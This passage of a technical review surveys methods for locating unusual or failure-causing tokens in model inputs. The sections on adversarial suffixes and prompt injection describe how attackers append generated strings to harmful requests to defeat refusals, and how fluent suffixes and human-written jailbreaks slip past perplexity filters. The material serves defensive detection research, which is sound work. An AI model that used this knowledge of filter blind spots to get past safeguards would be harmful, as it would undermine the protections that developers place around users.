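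This can't be the whole explanation for the random strings, because Isolation Forest and ECOD reached 0.82 with the same embeddings. The embeddings therefore contained enough information to separate many of the strings from ordinary words, but the distance to the nearest neighbour apparently didn't capture it. One possible reason is that max pooling gives a string with many pieces slightly high values in many features. ECOD adds up evidence from the separate features, while a distance may be dominated by features that vary a lot among ordinary words.

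A much simpler statistic might work better on such strings. *Broken-Token* (2025) detects encoded or encrypted prompts by computing the average number of characters per token. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, gives a string its own token only if the string occurs often enough in its training data. A common ten-letter word may therefore be a single token, whereas ten random letters may need five or six. The method needs no language model, but it can only detect text that splits into unusually short tokens.

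TokenCore's document scores, which average token scores, achieved an AUROC of 0.96 for negative reviews but only 0.59 for messages with random strings. A negative review may contain criticism throughout, but a random string occupies only a small part of a message, so averaging dilutes its signal.

Searching the memory bank also takes a lot of computation. With 10,000 training documents of 200 words each, the bank holds two million embeddings, and a new document of 200 words requires 400 million distance calculations. A detector with one embedding per document would need only 10,000. Approximate search can reduce the work, though it may miss the true nearest neighbour.

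### Adversarial suffixes

Flagging unusual tokens could help chatbot developers catch adversarial suffixes, which are computer-generated strings of tokens that attackers add to harmful requests. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but a suffix can sometimes prevent the refusal. Many early suffixes were a jumble of punctuation, word fragments and pieces of code, which should make them easy to detect.

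The first detectors scored the whole prompt. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, found that prompts with adversarial suffixes had extremely high perplexity under GPT-2. Perplexity alone also flagged many ordinary prompts, so they trained a classifier on both perplexity and prompt length in tokens. The classifier corrected the false alarms and caught most of the attacks in their test.

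*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested two perplexity filters with five chatbots. One filter scored the whole prompt. The other split the prompt into windows of ten tokens and used the highest perplexity of any window, which makes a short adversarial suffix harder to hide in a long prompt. The researchers set both thresholds just high enough to pass every harmful request that had no suffix, so that the filters would respond only to the suffix.

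Both filters caught almost every suffix in the basic test. But on average, the whole-prompt filter also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 9%, including 16% for one chatbot. Jain and colleagues conclude that rejecting so many legitimate requests would be unacceptable, though a system could send the flagged prompts for further checks instead. False alarms may affect some users more than others. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on Google's Gemini models, points out that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity.

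The online post on surprisal and entropy repeated the GPT-2 analysis and then looked at individual tokens. In ordinary requests, surprisal rose and fell with entropy, so surprisal minus entropy was slightly negative, about −0.2 on the normalised scale. In the suffixes, the difference was about 0.5, with little overlap between the two groups. The suffix tokens were improbable even where the model made fairly confident predictions. The post doesn't build a detector from this difference or measure how often one would raise false alarms.

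### Marking a continuous span

Applying a threshold to each token separately would miss some tokens in an adversarial suffix, because even a jumbled suffix can contain an ordinary word such as "please". It would also flag isolated rare words in normal text. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu, Wu et al., 2023) addresses both problems by taking neighbouring tokens into account.

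Their method gives each token i a label c_i, which is 1 if the token belongs to a suffix and 0 if it doesn't. It compares two explanations of the token. Under the first, the token comes from a language model, which gives it the probability p_i. Under the second, it comes from a random choice among N printable tokens, so its probability is 1/N. The method chooses the labels that minimise

Σ_i [(1 − c_i)(−log p_i) + c_i log N] + λ Σ_i |c_{i+1} − c_i| + μ Σ_i c_i

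The first sum is the total surprisal under the chosen explanations. The second adds a penalty λ every time the label changes, which favours long spans. The third makes suffix labels more or less likely in general, depending on the sign of μ.

The default settings are λ = 20 and μ = −1. If N is 50,000, log N is 10.8, so labelling a token as part of a suffix carries a penalty of 9.8. For a rare surname with a surprisal of 15, that label would lower the total penalty by 5.2. But in the middle of a sentence the label would have to change twice, adding 40, so the surname stays unmarked. Labelling a suffix of 20 tokens with an average surprisal of 13 lowers the total by 64 and adds only 20, because the suffix runs to the end of the prompt and the label changes just once. An ordinary "please" inside the suffix gets the same label, since leaving it out would need two more changes.

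Another version of the method gives each token a probability of belonging to a suffix. These probabilities can be shown as a heat map over the text. Computing either the best labels or the probabilities takes time proportional to the length of the prompt.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on 107 requests with suffixes and 107 without, using the smallest version of GPT-2 to compute the probabilities. The method classified every prompt correctly. With the default settings, 89% of the tokens it marked belonged to a suffix, and it marked 98% of all suffix tokens. The intersection over union was 0.88. This measure divides the number of tokens in both the marked span and the true suffix by the number in either, so 1 means a perfect match.

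The intersection over union was above 0.99 with Llama 2 models and settings chosen for each model. Hu and colleagues chose these settings to maximise that same measure and mention no separate prompts for doing so, so the results may be better than they would be on new attacks. The prompts without suffixes were short requests in plain English, so perfect classification on them is little evidence about false alarms on code or mathematics. Hu and colleagues also state that the method relies on suffixes being improbable and continuous, and that it may need changes if attacks produce a different kind of text.

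### When the tokens look ordinary

Some later attacks produce suffixes that read like normal text. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) tested whether a detector could still find them. They collected 1,012 prompts with suffixes from five automated methods and 1,012 harmless prompts for each of six chatbots. They chose the harmless prompts to match the perplexity of the more fluent attacks, so whole-prompt perplexity separated the two groups only about as well as chance, with AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.51.

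Their detector looks for a lasting change in the model's uncertainty. At each position it computes the entropy of the next token, H_t. It subtracts the median entropy over the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a developer puts before the user's text, and divides by a measure of how much that entropy varies. It then keeps a running total of the resulting values Z_t:

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + Z_t)

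In normal text, positive and negative values roughly cancel, and the total keeps returning to zero. Suppose the first four values in a prompt are 0.5, −0.8, 0.3 and −0.6, and every value in the suffix that follows is 0.8. The total is back at zero after the fourth token and then climbs by 0.8 per token. With a threshold of 5, the detector raises the alarm at the seventh token of the suffix. It estimates that the suffix began just after the last zero, which is correct here. No suffix token would stand out by itself, since 0.8 is well within the normal range.

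For the smaller Llama 2 model, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the windowed perplexity filter that Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose as the strongest competitor. On one of the six chatbots, the detector scored 0.82, below a perplexity filter's 0.85. Adding up evidence across tokens mattered more than using entropy. A running total of surprisal reached 0.92 on the Llama model, compared with 0.78 for the largest surprisal of any single token. The paper uses entropy mainly because the system prompt provides a convenient baseline for it.

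Alshaalan and Rodrigues report that 79.6% of the new detector's alarms fell inside the suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for windowed perplexity. These percentages include false alarms on harmless prompts, which made up the other 20.4% of the new detector's alarms. Among prompts that contained a suffix, all of the new detector's alarms fell inside it, as did 31% to 76% of windowed perplexity's. A running total also tends to raise the alarm late, which keeps alarms out of the text before the suffix. The comparison measures where the alarm occurred, not how accurately the detector estimated the start of the suffix.

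In the online post, suffix tokens had high surprisal where entropy was low, but this detector relies on entropy rising in the suffix. The two results come from different models and partly different attacks. If entropy does rise in fluent suffixes, subtracting it from surprisal would remove part of the evidence.

The detector also assumes that the suffix comes at the end of the user's prompt. It doesn't cover instructions hidden in a web page or email that a chatbot reads, which can be in the middle of a document and grammatically perfect. *PromptLocate* (2025) searches for these by splitting the document into segments and adding them one at a time to the text checked by a detector trained to recognise hidden instructions. It marks and removes the segment that first triggers the detector, then continues with the rest. To find other text that belongs to the attack, it checks whether a segment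 makes the text after it less probable, which would suggest that the segment doesn't belong there. The method relies on a trained detector and on how the segments fit together, rather than on whether any tokens are unusual.

People can also write prompts that get round a chatbot's refusals without using strange strings. In the online post, most such prompts had a GPT-2 perplexity between 20 and 60, well within the range for ordinary passages from a reading-comprehension test, so no perplexity threshold could separate the two. A detector of unusual tokens would also miss a false statement in good English, or a stray "not" that reverses a sentence's meaning.

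## Finding failure-causing tokens by changing the input

The main argument for changing the input to locate a failure is that it can reveal the effect of tokens that look ordinary. For example, a stray "not" may not stand out, but deleting it and running the model again shows whether it changed the answer.

Developers can also use the result to decide what to repair. *DDOR* (2026) studies chatbots that refuse harmless requests. In one example, a model refused to help with a misleading email for a security training exercise. A search through parts of the request traced the refusal to the words "create misleading". A developer could then train the model on harmless requests with similar wording.

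*Where RL Breaks* (2026) shows how locating a failure can guide the choice of training data, although it locates phrases in the model's output and does so without changing the input. Phrases such as "Let's recheck" appeared in about 7% of a small model's attempts at school mathematics problems. Those attempts succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 44% for the rest. The model had seen "let's recheck" many times in training but had not learned what to do after writing it. After further training on text containing such phrases, it used them more often and succeeded more often when it did.

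### Removing one token at a time

The simplest method is leave-one-out ablation. Let f(x) be the score of the wrong output for input x, such as the probability of the wrong label. The effect of token i is

Δ_i = f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ)

where x₋ᵢ is the input with token i deleted, masked or replaced. A positive value means that the token supported the wrong output.

Suppose the classifier in the earlier example gives the label "negative" a probability of 0.90 for "Oyelaran's debut is a trimuph". Changing the surname lowers this to 0.88, an effect of 0.02. Correcting the typo instead lowers it to 0.20, an effect of 0.70. Changing each token once in an input of L tokens requires L + 1 runs of the model, including one for the original.

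### Mutating every position in DNA and proteins

The equivalent method for biological sequences is in-silico mutagenesis, which means making mutations on a computer instead of in a laboratory. It replaces the element at each position with every possible alternative and records how the model's output changes. DNA has three alternatives at each position, so a fragment of 250 bases requires 751 runs, including one for the original. A protein of 300 amino acids requires 5,701 because each position has 19 alternatives.

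Suppose a classifier gives the wrong genus a probability of 0.9 for a DNA fragment. The three possible mutations at one position lower this to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8. The average drop is 0.4, but one of the mutations lowers the probability by only 0.1. Masking the position would give a single number, which could not show this difference between mutations.

Substitution also keeps the sequence the same length. Deleting a base would shift every later one, and in a protein-coding gene it would change how the cell groups them into threes. Most single substitutions leave DNA looking as ordinary as before. Proteins can be more sensitive, because some positions hardly vary in nature and a change there may produce a sequence unlike any the model was trained on.

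In-silico mutagenesis can't find a failure-causing base in every misclassified fragment. If the classifier has no label for the fragment's genus, no mutation can make the answer right, though the method can still show which bases support the wrong label. The method can also miss a pattern that occurs twice, since either copy may be enough to keep the output the same. Testing every pair of changes would reveal such patterns but would take hundreds of times as many runs.

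### When two tokens act together

Suppose a review contains two typos and a classifier gives it the wrong label. Let the score be 1 when the label is wrong and 0 when it is right. There are two cases to consider:

- Either typo is enough to cause the error. Correcting one leaves the label wrong, so leave-one-out gives both an effect of 0.
- The error occurs only when both typos are present. Correcting either one fixes the label, so leave-one-out gives both an effect of 1.

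Shapley values, which come from game theory, share the total effect between the tokens. They start with every token replaced and restore the original tokens one by one. Each token gets the change in the score that occurs when it returns, averaged over every possible order. In symbols, the value of token i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (L − |S| − 1)! / L!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S ranges over all sets of tokens that do not include i, and v(S) is the score when only the tokens in S have their original form.

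Two typos can be put back in only two orders. If either typo alone causes the error, the first one put back gets 1 and the second gets 0. If the error needs both typos, the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Each typo comes first in one order and second in the other, so its Shapley value, which averages over the orders, is ½ in both cases.

Another approach searches for a smallest set of original tokens that still causes the failure. The results of the three methods follow, with the smallest repair for comparison.

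| | Either typo is enough | Both typos are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Smallest subset that still fails | One of the typos | Both typos |
| Smallest correction that repairs the label | Both typos | One of the typos |

When an input contains two typos and either one alone is enough to cause the wrong label, leave-one-out misses both, because removing one leaves the other in place. Shapley values identify both typos but don't show how many need correcting. The smallest failing subset can also mislead a developer, because correcting it may not fix the failure. In this example, it contains only one typo, and correcting that typo leaves the label wrong.

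Calculating Shapley values exactly for L tokens requires a run for each of the 2^L subsets, which is about a million runs for 20 tokens and too many to compute for 200. Sampling a limited number of token orders reduces this. For example, 100 orders of 200 tokens take about 20,000 runs.

### Searching for a smaller input that still fails

Delta debugging reduces a failing input to a smaller one that still fails. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) uses it to shorten prompts that contain worked examples, and credits the main algorithm, ddmin, to Zeller and Hildebrandt. According to *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020), developers first used delta debugging on bug reports for the Mozilla browser, which often included long web pages with much irrelevant material.

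The algorithm splits the input into parts and tests each part alone. If one still causes the failure, the algorithm continues with that part. Otherwise, it removes one part at a time and tests what remains. If none of these tests reproduces the failure, it splits the input into smaller parts.

Suppose an input has eight tokens and the failure requires tokens 3 and 6. Neither half fails alone, so the algorithm tries quarters. No quarter fails alone, but the input still fails without tokens 1 and 2, so the algorithm drops them, then drops 7 and 8 for the same reason. It then tests single tokens, drops 4 and 5, and stops at 3 and 6 because removing either one makes the failure disappear.

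The subset that ddmin returns is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single token from it makes the failure disappear. A smaller failing subset may still exist, because ddmin doesn't try every combination. If one token alone causes the failure, ddmin needs about 2 log₂ L runs for an input of L tokens, or about 15 runs for 200 tokens. In the worst case, the number of runs grows roughly with the square of the length, to about 40,000 for 200 tokens.

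The search can also end with a shorter input that fails for a different reason. *SEDCoT* (2026), which uses delta debugging when language models translate programs from COBOL, gives the example of a program that crashes on both "abc" and "ab". A search that checks only for a crash shrinks "abc" to "ab", even if the two crashes have different causes. SEDCoT therefore first tries to repair the program using the full input, and shrinks the input only in the last round.

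The same problem can affect a text classifier. If the search deletes words from the review with "trimuph" until only "a" remains, the classifier still assigns a label. If that label is "negative", the search has preserved the label but lost the typo that caused the original error. Replacing words with ordinary alternatives instead of deleting them makes this less likely.

DDOR's example needs a further check for a similar reason. The fragment "create misleading" leaves out the training exercise that made the request harmless, so refusing the fragment alone might be reasonable. To test whether these words caused the original refusal, a developer could rephrase them in the full request and see whether the model then helps.

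### Following gradients back to the input

Gradient methods estimate the effects of many small changes at once. The gradient of f shows how quickly the score would change if any one number in the input changed slightly. For text, those numbers are the values in the token embeddings.

A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the input, so it can miss a token whose effect has already levelled off. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a straight path from an uninformative baseline x⁰ to the real input x:

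e_i = (x_i − x_i⁰) × (1/k) Σ_j ∂f(x⁰ + (j/k)(x − x⁰)) / ∂x_i

Here j runs from 1 to k, the number of steps. A text token's score is the sum of e_i over all the values in its embedding. The attributions for the whole input add up to approximately f(x) − f(x⁰), the difference in score between the input and the baseline.

In the example with two typos, let a and b each range from 0 for the correct spelling to 1 for the typo. A smooth score for the first case is a + b − ab, and one for the second is ab. At the actual input, where a and b are both 1, both gradients are 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, which matches leave-one-out. Averaged as a and b increase together from 0 to 1, both gradients are ½ in each case, which matches the Shapley values.

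*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) used 25 steps and a black image as the baseline. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, however long the input is. The path between two token embeddings also includes points that represent no real token, so the model may respond unpredictably there.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compared methods for finding tokens whose removal lowers a classifier's confidence, and integrated gradients did worse than direct search. The methods typically had a limit of 1,000 forward and backward passes. On a set of yes-or-no questions, removing the tokens that integrated gradients selected lowered confidence by 17 percentage points on average. Trying random sets of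 tokens and keeping the best lowered it by 56 points, and a local search, which adjusts sets of tokens and keeps each improvement, lowered it by 73. The search methods had an advantage because they chose tokens by the same measure that the test used.

The table compares the number of model runs for an input of 200 tokens.

| Method | Runs for L tokens | Runs for 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | L + 1 | 201 |
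| In-silico mutagenesis, DNA | 3L + 1 | 601 |
| In-silico mutagenesis, protein | 19L + 1 | 3,801 |
| Integrated gradients, 25 steps | 25, each with a backward pass | 25 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2^L | About 10^60 |
| Shapley values from 100 orders | About 100L | About 20,000 |
| Delta debugging | About 2 log₂ L to L² + 3L | About 15 to 40,600 |

### Tracing the failures of language models

A language model's output has many tokens, so attribution has to begin by choosing which part to explain. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, start from the first output token at which an answer goes wrong. Four language models propose this token and people check the proposals. The researchers then look for an alternative token that puts the answer back on a correct path, and attribute the difference between the two logits to the tokens before them:

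Δℓ = ℓ(wrong token) − ℓ(right token)

The study uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with this difference and divides it among the inputs of each layer, working back to the tokens. One backward pass scores every token, whereas leave-one-out would need a separate run for each token. This makes the method practical for the study's agent tasks, whose inputs averaged more than 12,000 tokens.

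To check the scores, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens in 60 failures. Masking an average of 1.7 tokens made the model prefer a different output token in every case. With plain gradients, it took an average of 3.7 tokens and worked in 97% of cases. The new output token could also be wrong, although the paper calls the change a fix. The results show that the masked tokens influenced the error, but they may not all have caused it.

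This analysis suited only the 17% to 41% of failures on each benchmark that produced a clean pair of wrong and right tokens. On the agent tasks and a test of following instructions, the researchers found no suitable alternative token for about two thirds of the failures. Allowing alternatives that don't fully repair the answer might include more cases. In a check on 12 failures, about 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring tokens stayed the same when the researchers used other plausible alternatives.

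The most common cause was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant part of its input. In one case, a user asked for a travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare without commas, and a small model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls," ending the phrase with a comma. The word "commas" in the instruction made a larger model less likely to produce that comma, but it did not have this effect on the small model. Deleting "commas" would not repair the answer, because the small model failed by giving the word too little weight. A search for tokens that push the model towards an error can miss such a failure unless someone already knows which words should have mattered.

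Attribution also left many errors in mathematics unexplained. In one case, the model's preference came mainly from internal biases and the special token that marks the beginning of a text, and the reasoning in the prompt had little influence. A developer may not find a word to fix in such a prompt.

Attribution to a single output token can also hide the effect of the prompt, because the model's earlier output is part of its input. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) describes the mistake of concluding that the prompt did not matter because earlier output tokens have high scores, when the prompt may have caused the model to generate those tokens. A developer can measure the prompt's full effect by attributing the whole answer to the prompt alone. Tan and colleagues include earlier output tokens in their maps, so a low score for part of the prompt may understate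 its effect.

For long prompts, researchers often score sentences or documents instead of tokens. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) calls this context attribution, and also applies attribution to the intermediate reasoning that some models write before answering. *SelfCite* (2025) describes an earlier method, ContextCite, which works in three steps:

- It removes random sets of sentences from the context.
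- It measures how probable the original answer remains each time.
- It fits a linear model that predicts this probability, on a transformed scale, from the sentences that were present. The fitting method sets many of the weights to zero, which leaves a short list of influential sentences.

This requires one run per random set, and the number of sets can be much smaller than the number of possible subsets. But a linear model gives each sentence a fixed weight, so it can't fully represent sentences that matter only in combination. The units can also be retrieved documents or earlier parts of a conversation, as *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) notes. If the language model learned a fact in training, removing a document that states it may not change the output. This resembles the case in which either typo is enough to cause the failure, except that one of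 the two sources of the fact is outside the input.

Attribution can also be a step towards detection. *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues) divides the probability of each output token among seven sources before looking for hallucinations in answers based on retrieved documents. The sources include the user's question, the documents, the earlier output and the network's feed-forward layers, which other researchers have linked to stored knowledge. This division can show whether an answer drew on the documents, but identifying the responsible passage requires finer attribution.

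Attribution may miss the relevant text even when it is in the prompt. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) examined cases in which a model copied the right answer from its context, but the answer was not among the five tokens with the highest attribution scores. The study selected 50 cases from each of four datasets because they had this fault, so they don't show how common it is.

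### When the changed input is unfamiliar

The main objection to all these methods is that an input with tokens missing may itself be OOD. The output may then change because the model wasn't trained on such inputs, not because the missing tokens mattered.

Hooker and colleagues demonstrated the problem with images. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% on ordinary photographs to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network failed mainly because it had not learned to use such images.

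The objection is weaker for leave-one-out on long texts, because deleting one word from a paragraph is a much smaller change. It is more serious for Shapley values and delta debugging, which test many inputs with most of their tokens missing.

Hase and colleagues agree that unfamiliar inputs are a problem, but they reject part of this argument. They point out that, for a particular trained model, replacing the tokens certainly caused the change in output. The problem is that the result may depend on accidents of training that people don't expect an explanation to reflect.

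Their example is a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word always leaves the same input, a single mask token, which the model never saw when it was trained for the task. Suppose the model gives "delightful" a 0.9 probability of being positive. If it also gives the mask 0.9, "delightful" appears to have no effect. If another model, started from different random weights, gives "delightful" 0.9 but the mask 0.1, the word appears to have an effect of 0.8. The two results differ only because the models respond differently to the mask, and neither model learned that response from the sentiment data.

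### Making the changes more ordinary

One response is to train the model on inputs with missing tokens. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training example that kept only 5% to 50% of its tokens. This lowered accuracy on normal inputs by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets. Accuracy on inputs with tokens removed improved by up to 22.9 points and no longer depended much on the removal method.

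The training also made it harder to find tokens whose removal lowered the model's confidence. Removing the tokens found by random search lowered confidence less on every dataset, by as much as 24 points. Hase and colleagues conclude that some of the large effects in ordinary models occur because unfamiliar inputs make it easier to push confidence towards 0 or 1.

However, retraining can't fully explain a failure in a deployed model, because it produces a different model that may not make the same mistake. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their method, which retrains a network to compare attribution methods. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also finds that such comparisons favour blurry attributions.

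Without retraining, the choice of replacement matters more. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing random tokens from the inputs of the language models BERT and RoBERTa. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the tokens with a mask token or blocked the model's attention to them. Setting the token embeddings to zero gave accuracy up to 10 points lower than using a mask token, and deleting the tokens gave accuracy up to 5 points lower than blocking attention.

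Another response is to replace the removed tokens with plausible alternatives. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) used a language model to rewrite the tokens that an attribution method had marked as important. It tested the rewritten texts by their likelihood and found that they consistently remained in-distribution, including for models trained to follow instructions. This supports using plausible replacements, although likelihood is an imperfect test of whether a text is familiar to a model.

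A language model used to generate plausible replacements might restore the word that the test was meant to remove, which would hide that word's effect. A replacement might also change the correct answer, so an automatic search needs some way to check for this.

Averaging over several replacements makes the result depend less on any one of them. With K alternatives for token i, the effect becomes

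E_i = f(x) − (1/K) Σ_k f(x with alternative k in position i)

Suppose a classifier mislabels a review, and we try ten other surnames in place of the one in the text. If only one of them changes the label, the classifier may be unfamiliar with that name, and averaging over all ten shows that changing the surname usually makes no difference. If nine out of ten replacements for another word change the label, an odd replacement is unlikely to be the cause. Testing ten alternatives at each position of a 200-token input takes 2,001 runs, including one on the original input, plus the work of generating the alternatives.

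In the comparison by Hase and colleagues, averaging was often more than 10 points less accurate than the best method. They used a language model to fill in the missing tokens and combined the classifier's predictions for the different versions. However, they removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, and a language model filling so many gaps can easily produce a fluent sentence with a different meaning. The lower accuracy may therefore be due to changed content as well as unfamiliar input, so it is weaker evidence about averaging over replacements for a single token.

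## What whole-input scores measure

A high AUROC shows that a score separates two collections of inputs, but not which difference between them the score responds to. News articles and chat dialogues, for example, differ in subject, style, length and layout, and some of these differences may not affect the model's accuracy. The score may still respond to them, as likelihood did to GC-content in the bacteria study. Researchers can find out what a score measures by holding some of the differences constant or by comparing the score directly with the model's errors.

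### Background shift and semantic shift

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide a text's features into semantic and background ones, much as the bacteria study did for DNA, but define each kind by its relation to the label. Semantic features help determine the label, as "best" and "beautifully" do in a review. Background features, such as the word "movie", are equally common under every label. Moving from film reviews to book reviews is mainly a background shift, which Lang and colleagues call a non-semantic shift. A request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking assistant is a semantic shift because it belongs to a new class.

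The paper predicts that a classifier's confidence will respond only to semantic shift. Let φ_s be the semantic features of input x and φ_b the background features. If the two groups are independent, Bayes' rule gives

p(y | x) ∝ p(φ_b | y) p(φ_s | y) p(y) ∝ p(φ_s | y) p(y)

The background term drops out of the confidence score because it is the same for every label y. A density score estimates p(x) = p(φ_s) p(φ_b), which includes the background term, so it responds to any change in the text, whether or not the change matters for the task. In a simulation with 200 artificial features, the density score improved as the background shift grew, but the confidence score did not.

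On real text, Arora and colleagues compared the maximum softmax probability of a RoBERTa classifier with perplexity under GPT-2, with both models trained on the in-distribution texts. Maximum softmax probability did better in two tests with new classes, with AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.89 compared with 0.60 and 0.75 for perplexity. Perplexity did better in 11 of 12 tests with a new domain. Five of the 12 tests appear below. The SNLI, MNLI and RTE datasets contain sentence pairs, and the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from the other.

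| Training data | New data | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, confidence | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | Business reviews | 0.987 | 0.575 | +0.6 |
| Business reviews | Short film reviews | 0.989 | 0.859 | −9.3 |
| SNLI | RTE | 0.946 | 0.787 | −22.6 |
| RTE | SNLI | 0.812 | 0.451 | +6.9 |
| MNLI | RTE | 0.680 | 0.765 | −8.3 |

Perplexity separated business reviews from film reviews almost perfectly, yet the film-review classifier was slightly more accurate on the business reviews, so withholding every unfamiliar review would not have improved accuracy. A simple classifier that only counted words, trained on labelled examples from both sources, also told them apart easily, with an AUROC of at least 0.967 in all 12 tests.

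Confidence appears to be the weaker detector in these tests, but its AUROC tracked the drop in accuracy more closely than perplexity's did. Across the 12 pairs, the rank correlation between AUROC and the drop in accuracy, calculated from the paper's figures, is 0.83 for confidence and 0.20 for perplexity. This comparison is rough because the pairs reuse six datasets, but it fits Arora and colleagues' explanation for the low AUROCs. A well-calibrated classifier that handles the new domain correctly should also be confident about it, so its confidence can't be used to detect that the domain is new.

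Confidence failed completely on some challenge datasets, which test whether a classifier relies on misleading cues. For instance, a classifier that has learned to treat shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from another may confidently but wrongly conclude that "The man bit the dog" follows from "The dog bit the man". Perplexity did slightly better on the challenge data, but repetition could make it misleadingly low, because a language model gives repeated text a high probability.

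### Length

Averaging surprisal over a text doesn't fully remove the effect of length. It dilutes odd tokens in long texts and leaves the scores of short texts noisier. Suppose token surprisals are independent, with a mean of 4 nats and a standard deviation of 3. The standard deviation of the average is 3/√400, or 0.15, over 400 tokens, but 1 over nine tokens. A threshold of 4.25 then flags about 5% of the long texts and 40% of the short ones, although both come from the same source. The first few tokens of a text also have little context, which tends to raise the average of a short text further.

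Scores based on attention have a different problem. In a model that reads from left to right, each token spreads its attention weights over itself and the tokens before it. At position t there are t weights, so their entropy can be at most log t. Averaged over a text of T tokens, this maximum is

(1/T) Σ_t log t ≈ log T − 1

The maximum entropy is about 2.1 nats for 20 tokens and 4.3 for 200. Real attention weights may have much lower entropy, but a detector that learned the normal range from short texts can still flag long ones as abnormal.

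*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) measures how much text length contributes to the apparent success of several scores. It uses length matching, which sorts the normal and anomalous texts into bins by token count and keeps equal numbers of each class in every bin. If a bin contains 40 normal messages and 10 spam messages, length matching keeps all the spam and 10 randomly chosen normal messages. It discards bins that contain only one class. The score's AUROC on the remaining texts shows whether it still works when both classes have similar lengths.

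The study computed four scores from the internal vectors of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. All four compare a text with normal examples only:

- Input-D²H combines the spread of the token vectors with the movement of the most attended tokens from layer to layer.
- CED-1C adjusts a text's distance from the normal examples by comparing it with the distances of selected reference texts.
- Input-TV measures how much a text's distance from the normal examples changes between layers.
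- Trajectory distance is a Mahalanobis distance on nine features that describe how the vectors change across the layers.

The table gives AUROCs before and after matching.

| Score | Spam, all texts | Spam, matched | Jailbreaks, all texts | Jailbreaks, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-D²H | 0.919 | 0.530 | 0.836 | 0.455 |
| CED-1C | 0.890 | 0.828 | 0.839 | 0.626 |
| Input-TV | 0.528 | 0.805 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
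| Trajectory distance | 0.828 | 0.848 | 0.765 | 0.850 |

Before length matching, the spam messages were on average 2.3 times as long as the normal ones, and the jailbreak prompts (attempts to get around a chatbot's refusals) were 3.3 times as long as the harmless ones. Input-D²H had the best AUROC on spam before matching and the worst afterwards, so it may have detected little except length. Input-TV improved after matching because the difference in length had hidden a useful signal.

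The published method behind Input-D²H was designed for a model's answers rather than its inputs, so these results don't discredit it. Matching left only 30% of the spam test set, or 59 messages of each class, and the results apply only to lengths that both classes share. If spam really is longer than ordinary messages, a spam filter can reasonably use length, but the score will miss a short spam message and flag a long message from a friend.

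Length may also partly explain why Zhang and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.960 for plain likelihood on spam text messages, since their score summed surprisal over the whole message. In Saghir's length-matched test, average surprisal had an AUROC of only 0.298, so the spam was usually more predictable per token than the normal messages. But the two results come from different models, and Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned theirs on ordinary messages, so length is probably not the only reason for the gap.

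### When anomalous inputs look more typical

Matching for length exposed another problem with trajectory distance. In a collection of tweets, hateful tweets scored as slightly more typical than ordinary ones, with an AUROC of 0.444. A linear classifier trained on the same nine features, with labelled examples of hate speech and toxic chats, reached 0.644 on these tweets, so the features did contain useful information. On the toxic chats, the classifier reached 0.656 and the distance only 0.457.

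The distance failed because the hateful tweets were more alike. For any group of texts, the mean squared distance from the normal examples is the sum of two terms:

E[d²] = (ν − μ)ᵀ P (ν − μ) + tr(PC)

Here μ is the mean of the normal examples, P is the inverse of their covariance matrix (with a small adjustment for stability), ν is the group's mean and C is its covariance. The first term measures how far the group's mean is from μ, and the second measures how widely the group's members spread around ν.

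In one dimension, suppose normal tweets have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so their mean squared distance from 0 is 0 + 1 = 1. If hateful tweets have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, their mean squared distance from 0 is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The hateful tweets are closer to 0 on average, even though their mean is further away. The real hateful tweets and toxic chats both showed this pattern.

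Saghir tested the explanation by moving the hateful tweets' feature values away from their centre until they were as spread out as those of the other tweets. The AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545, but the new value's confidence interval still included 0.5. Spam messages were more spread out than normal ones, and equalising the spread lowered the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636. The adjustment requires knowing which texts are anomalous, so it can't be used as a correction in practice.

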